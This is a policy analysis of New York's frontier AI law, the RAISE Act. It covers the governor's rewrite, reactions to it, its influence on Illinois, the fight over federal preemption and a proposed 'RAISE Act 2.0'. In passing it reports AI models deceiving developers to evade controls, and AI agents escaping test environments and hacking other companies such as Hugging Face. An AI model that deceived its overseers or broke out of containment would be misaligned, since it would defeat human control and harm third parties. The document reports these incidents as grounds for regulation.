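The 72-hour deadline was the gain that got the most attention. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) called it a significant reversal, since the governor's draft had allowed 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. But the list of incidents matters more than the speed of reporting, and that list still came from SB 53. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, the developer has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Under the bill as passed, evidence that the theft had increased the risk of critical harm was enough. Gounardes' communications director, Billy Richling, told Public Press that the sponsors had written their version "to close a loophole".

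Lapowsky described California's wording as requiring reports only after harm has occurred. That is nearly right, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if its behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. With a 72-hour deadline, the state could learn of that kind of incident before it causes harm, while in most other cases it would just learn of a disaster sooner.

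The sponsors also obtained stronger wording on safety plans. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" risks, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Lawyers disagree about whether this difference matters. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' framework requirements as identical. New York's attorney general could use the wording to argue against a vague plan that might pass in California. But the wording does not restore the standard in the bill as passed, which required protections good enough to reduce the risk appropriately, so a company can now comply by describing a weak safeguard in great detail.

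The new office in the Department of Financial Services may be the most valuable concession. It can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting and publication requirements, a power that California's law does not give its Office of Emergency Services. In principle, the office could use this power to ask for earlier warning of stolen weights. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, but the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

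### What the rewrite removed

The release ban was the largest loss. It had also covered a company's own use of a model, because the New York State Senate text included such use in its definition of "deploy," except for purposes such as training and testing. The rewrite also removed a separate clause that had required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deployment. Without these two clauses, the law holds a company to whatever safety framework the company has chosen to write.

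The compute test and the distillation rule were also dropped. One of Lapowsky's sources, thinking of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said that dropping the distillation rule "let China off the hook". That was an overstatement, since the rule had done little about companies that only copied other firms' models.

Some accounts make the losses look larger than they were. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists annual audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions the amendment removed, but legislators had cut both before the vote in June. The amended law is weaker than California's on whistleblowers, because New York declined to copy that section of SB 53. In a few other areas, copying California made the law stricter than the bill as passed. It has California's lower casualty threshold, and it requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments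 whenever they release a new model and to report regularly on the risks of internal use.

The legislature kept its side of the deal, but slowly. The Assembly passed the amendment on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendment moved the law's starting date to 1 January 2027, but the original bill was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it. On those dates, the release ban appears to have been in force in New York for eight days.

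## Reactions to the amended law and its influence on other states

After Hochul signed, the sponsors called the deal a victory. Gounardes told City & State that tech companies and investors had tried to write their own AI safety laws, and that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country". Bores said the negotiations had moved New York beyond California's SB 53 and proved that the California law was "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry had claimed it was.

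The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) supports the sponsors' claim to "the strongest law in the country" by listing where New York went further than California. The list includes the concessions from the December negotiation and a requirement that the new oversight office publish an annual report on AI safety. The comparison with California's SB 53 is mostly accurate, although it omits that law's whistleblower protections, which New York did not copy. But SB 53 was the only other law of its kind, so "the strongest" meant the stronger of two. The sponsors did not compare the law with the bill they had passed in June, which was stricter on most of the points that mattered to the campaign.

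On 15 December The Tech Oversight Project was still urging Hochul to sign the bill "as passed by the legislature". Five days later its director, Sacha Haworth, called the signing "a key victory" and a rebuke to the technology industry's influence in the White House. The group evidently knew about the deal, because its statement praised the new state office, which came out of the December negotiation. The statement did not mention the release ban or the smaller fines. The group had good reasons to celebrate anyway, because a veto had been a real possibility and a super PAC was still attacking Bores over the bill. But those reasons would have applied to almost any version Hochul signed, so the praise is weak evidence about the quality of this one.

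Other AI safety advocates criticized the amendments for considerably watering down the act, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, which did not name any of these critics. Their argument is strong, because the amendments removed the release ban and much of the amended law only repeated California's. The campaign failed the test that The Tech Oversight Project itself had set on 15 December.

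In *Show Your Work* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complained that New York's audit requirement was "quietly stripped" after heavy industry influence. But legislators had cut the audits before the vote in June 2025, so the complaint is about their compromise, not Hochul's rewrite. It does support the view that the bill's dilution began before it reached her.

Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, took a third view. He applauded both states for "initial steps" but said their laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line for legislation", according to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. He called transparency a baseline for any kind of oversight. Bores similarly described the law as a foundation for further legislation. This view is compatible with thinking that Hochul conceded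 too much. It is also partly a prediction of further legislation, which later events in Illinois and New York have begun to test.

### Approval from the industry

After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025), which had criticized the bill in June, thanked Hochul and called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told The New York Times that he still preferred a single federal standard but that having New York join California was "a big step in the right direction". Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

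The American Innovators Network had a more mixed reaction. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the group's director, Vanessa Day, said it shared the act's intent and appreciated Hochul's amendments, but worried that the law added to a patchwork of state rules for small developers. That worry had little basis by then, since even the law's lighter duties apply only to companies that train a frontier model, which very few startups can afford to do.

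Approval from former opponents may be evidence that the amendments weakened the law. They supported it after the text changed, and Tech:NYC praised the alignment with California's law that had led to the loss of the release ban advocates wanted. Their approval may also be evidence that the standard is workable. Companies that have publicly welcomed a law will find it harder to argue later that nobody can comply with it, and legislators in other states can quote them. Both can be true, since a law can be weaker than its supporters wanted and still be useful. A better test than approval is whether the companies would also accept duties they did not already have in California.

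In 2026, an Illinois bill, SB 315, required annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York does. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The two companies' approval of a law therefore does not by itself show that it requires nothing new of them. Their support for SB 315 also does not show that they would accept a release ban, because the audits check only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its framework, pass the audit and still release a risky model.

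### How much Illinois took from New York

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it unanimously, and only five senators had voted against it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as modeled on those of California and New York. That description alone does not show what New York contributed, because New York had taken most of its own text from California. Provisions that only one of the two states had are more useful evidence. The table draws on the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and on the texts of the two earlier laws.

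| Provision in Illinois's SB 315 | In California's SB 53? | In New York's amended law? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework on ten subjects | Yes | Yes |
| Main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | No, 15 days | Yes |
| Fines of up to $3 million for later violations | No, $1 million | Yes |
| Ownership statements, and fees to fund oversight | No | Yes |
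| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |
| Ban on local AI rules | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audits | No | No |

The 72-hour deadline could be a coincidence, because the European Union's data protection law sets the same deadline for reporting data breaches. The ownership statements and the exact pair of fines are much harder to explain unless Illinois borrowed from New York. The timing also fits, because Illinois legislators added the ownership statements and fees in May 2026, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026), less than two months after Hochul signed the amended law. They drew on suggestions from Illinois's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, any of which could have brought New York's text to them.

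Supporters of the Illinois bill cited New York. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead together on "aligned frameworks" and create a de facto national direction. The bill's sponsors gave other reasons in their reported remarks. Senator Mary Edly-Allen said at the signing that Illinois would not wait for Congress. Representative Daniel Didech had said he would prefer a federal approach, according to IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*.

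The sponsors in the three states now work together openly. On 3 September 2026, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, called on AI companies to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development that third parties could verify. Didech, Edly-Allen and SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, also signed the statement. But they issued it two months after SB 315 became law, so it cannot show where the Illinois drafters got their text.

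California appears to have supplied the template for Illinois's law, and New York several of the terms that made it stricter, so Bores was right that SB 53 would not be a ceiling. But Illinois took those terms from the amended law, not the bill that advocates had asked Hochul to sign, and it adopted neither the release ban nor the spending test.

Legislators sought a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists", according to Schweikert. A state that wanted to match both existing laws had to meet the stricter one wherever they differed. But Jeremy Kudon, by then the American Innovators Network's executive director, objected that the audits violated a principle "set out at the very beginning", that three states would follow the same framework in the first year. Five months earlier, his group had complained that New York's law added to a patchwork of state laws.

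It is less clear that the template will lead to stronger laws. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked whether such laws would be a springboard or would lock in "relatively modest baseline accountability standards" for the long term. Illinois is one example of a state that built on the template. Michigan and Massachusetts may be others. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in both states alongside the three enacted laws as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. That does not show that either state copied New York, however, since their legislators could have worked directly from SB 53.

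### The dispute over federal preemption

Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states whose AI laws conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and it threatened some of their federal funding. The order did not cancel any state law, but Levi and colleagues thought a lawsuit against New York was likely.

The law's supporters treated the signing as defiance. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* quotes Bores as saying that "we defeated Trump's" attempt to stop the RAISE Act by executive action. His claim was premature, because the executive order relied on lawsuits that the government had not yet had time to bring. But no challenge had stopped the law by November 2026, when New York began to register developers.

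Hochul used the law to argue that states had to act, saying that New York and California had created "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind. This was a better answer to the patchwork objection than she could have given with the bill as passed, and it is one benefit of the rewrite. Gounardes (2025) had made a more hostile argument in November, before the order came out. He said that technology companies and investors wanted no regulation at all, and that they favored preemption because it was cheaper to buy off the president and Congress than 50 state legislatures.

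Some objections to state AI laws remain even when the laws match. In September 2026 a White House official repeated the complaint about conflicting state laws but added that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". This second objection applies to a de facto national standard set by three Democratic-led states, and it becomes stronger the more closely those states agree. Supporters can reply that Congress could end the problem at any time by passing its own law.

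By the summer of 2026, federal proposals were drawing on the state measures. On 2 June OpenAI published a plan for what it called "reverse federalism". Congress would write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The legal research group LawAI noted that the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also contained transparency and reporting duties similar to those in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

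Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require annual audits, registration and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would also displace the three state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that nothing in the bill tied the preemption to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, perhaps on free speech grounds, the states would still be unable to enforce their own. The post argued that one added sentence would fix this, and acknowledged that the preemption was fairly narrow, covering transparency, audits and incident reporting.

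A federal law of this kind would be a mixed success for the campaign. It would extend most of New York's requirements to the whole country and add the audits that New York's legislators gave up, but it would also end New York's power to go further on the same subjects. The amended law already lets a developer comply by following a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent.

### New York in 2026

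On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the new oversight office, nine months after she signed the act and just over three months before enforcement was due to begin. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director. The office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), can recommend changes to the act, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

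Hochul also said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" to turn off a model in an emergency. She called Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, described her comments as a significant about-face from a governor who had watered down the bill a year earlier. Her tone had changed, and in July she had ordered a year-long moratorium on building large data centers. But circumstances had changed too. Over the summer, AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies, and AI executives had called for a slowdown.

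A kill switch would not replace the release ban, because it would work only after something had gone wrong and would do little about a model whose weights other people had already downloaded. Hochul had also only raised the possibility of one.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, with Cristy Phillips as its incoming leader and hiring still under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In September, James's office had publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, though the act still does not protect them from retaliation.

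On 28 October Hochul signed a bill that addressed parents' concerns more directly than the RAISE Act. The bill, sponsored by Bores and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, prohibits companion chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm among users under 18. In their letter of December 2025, the parents had wrongly said that the RAISE Act contained such a rule. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide after developing a relationship with a chatbot, called the new law "a significant step forward", as quoted in BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

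At the end of October Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill that they call the RAISE Act 2.0. They justified it by the recent incidents rather than by what Hochul had removed, but much of it would restore lost provisions in a new form, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026):

- It would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. This threshold is far higher than the old one of $100 million in compute, but it would again reach well-funded companies with nothing to sell.
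- Developers would have to report a significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours, so the state could again learn of some dangers before they caused harm.
- Independent examiners with state licenses would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. That goes further than the Illinois audits.
- The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. This is the closest the bill comes to the release ban, though the state would have to act first, whereas the ban put the duty on the developer.

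Fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so after ten days they would match the maximums in the bill as passed. Unlike the 2025 text, the new bill would also require companies to report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and would let DIGIT limit the computing power they used for training and automated research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

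Encode AI, which had backed the original bill, supports the new one. Ben Snyder, its director of state policy, told StateScoop that every major frontier company had seen its models take actions "they really weren't supposed to". He considered the independent examiners one of the most important provisions, because most of what regulators know about AI risks comes from the companies or from employees who speak out and sometimes lose their careers for it. He cited a July incident in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside researchers who investigated it had limited access to company information and only a few days to work.

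In early November the bill was before the Senate Rules Committee. New York's two-year legislative term ends on 31 December 2026, so unless lawmakers act before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. If it passes, the governor can again ask for a chapter amendment.
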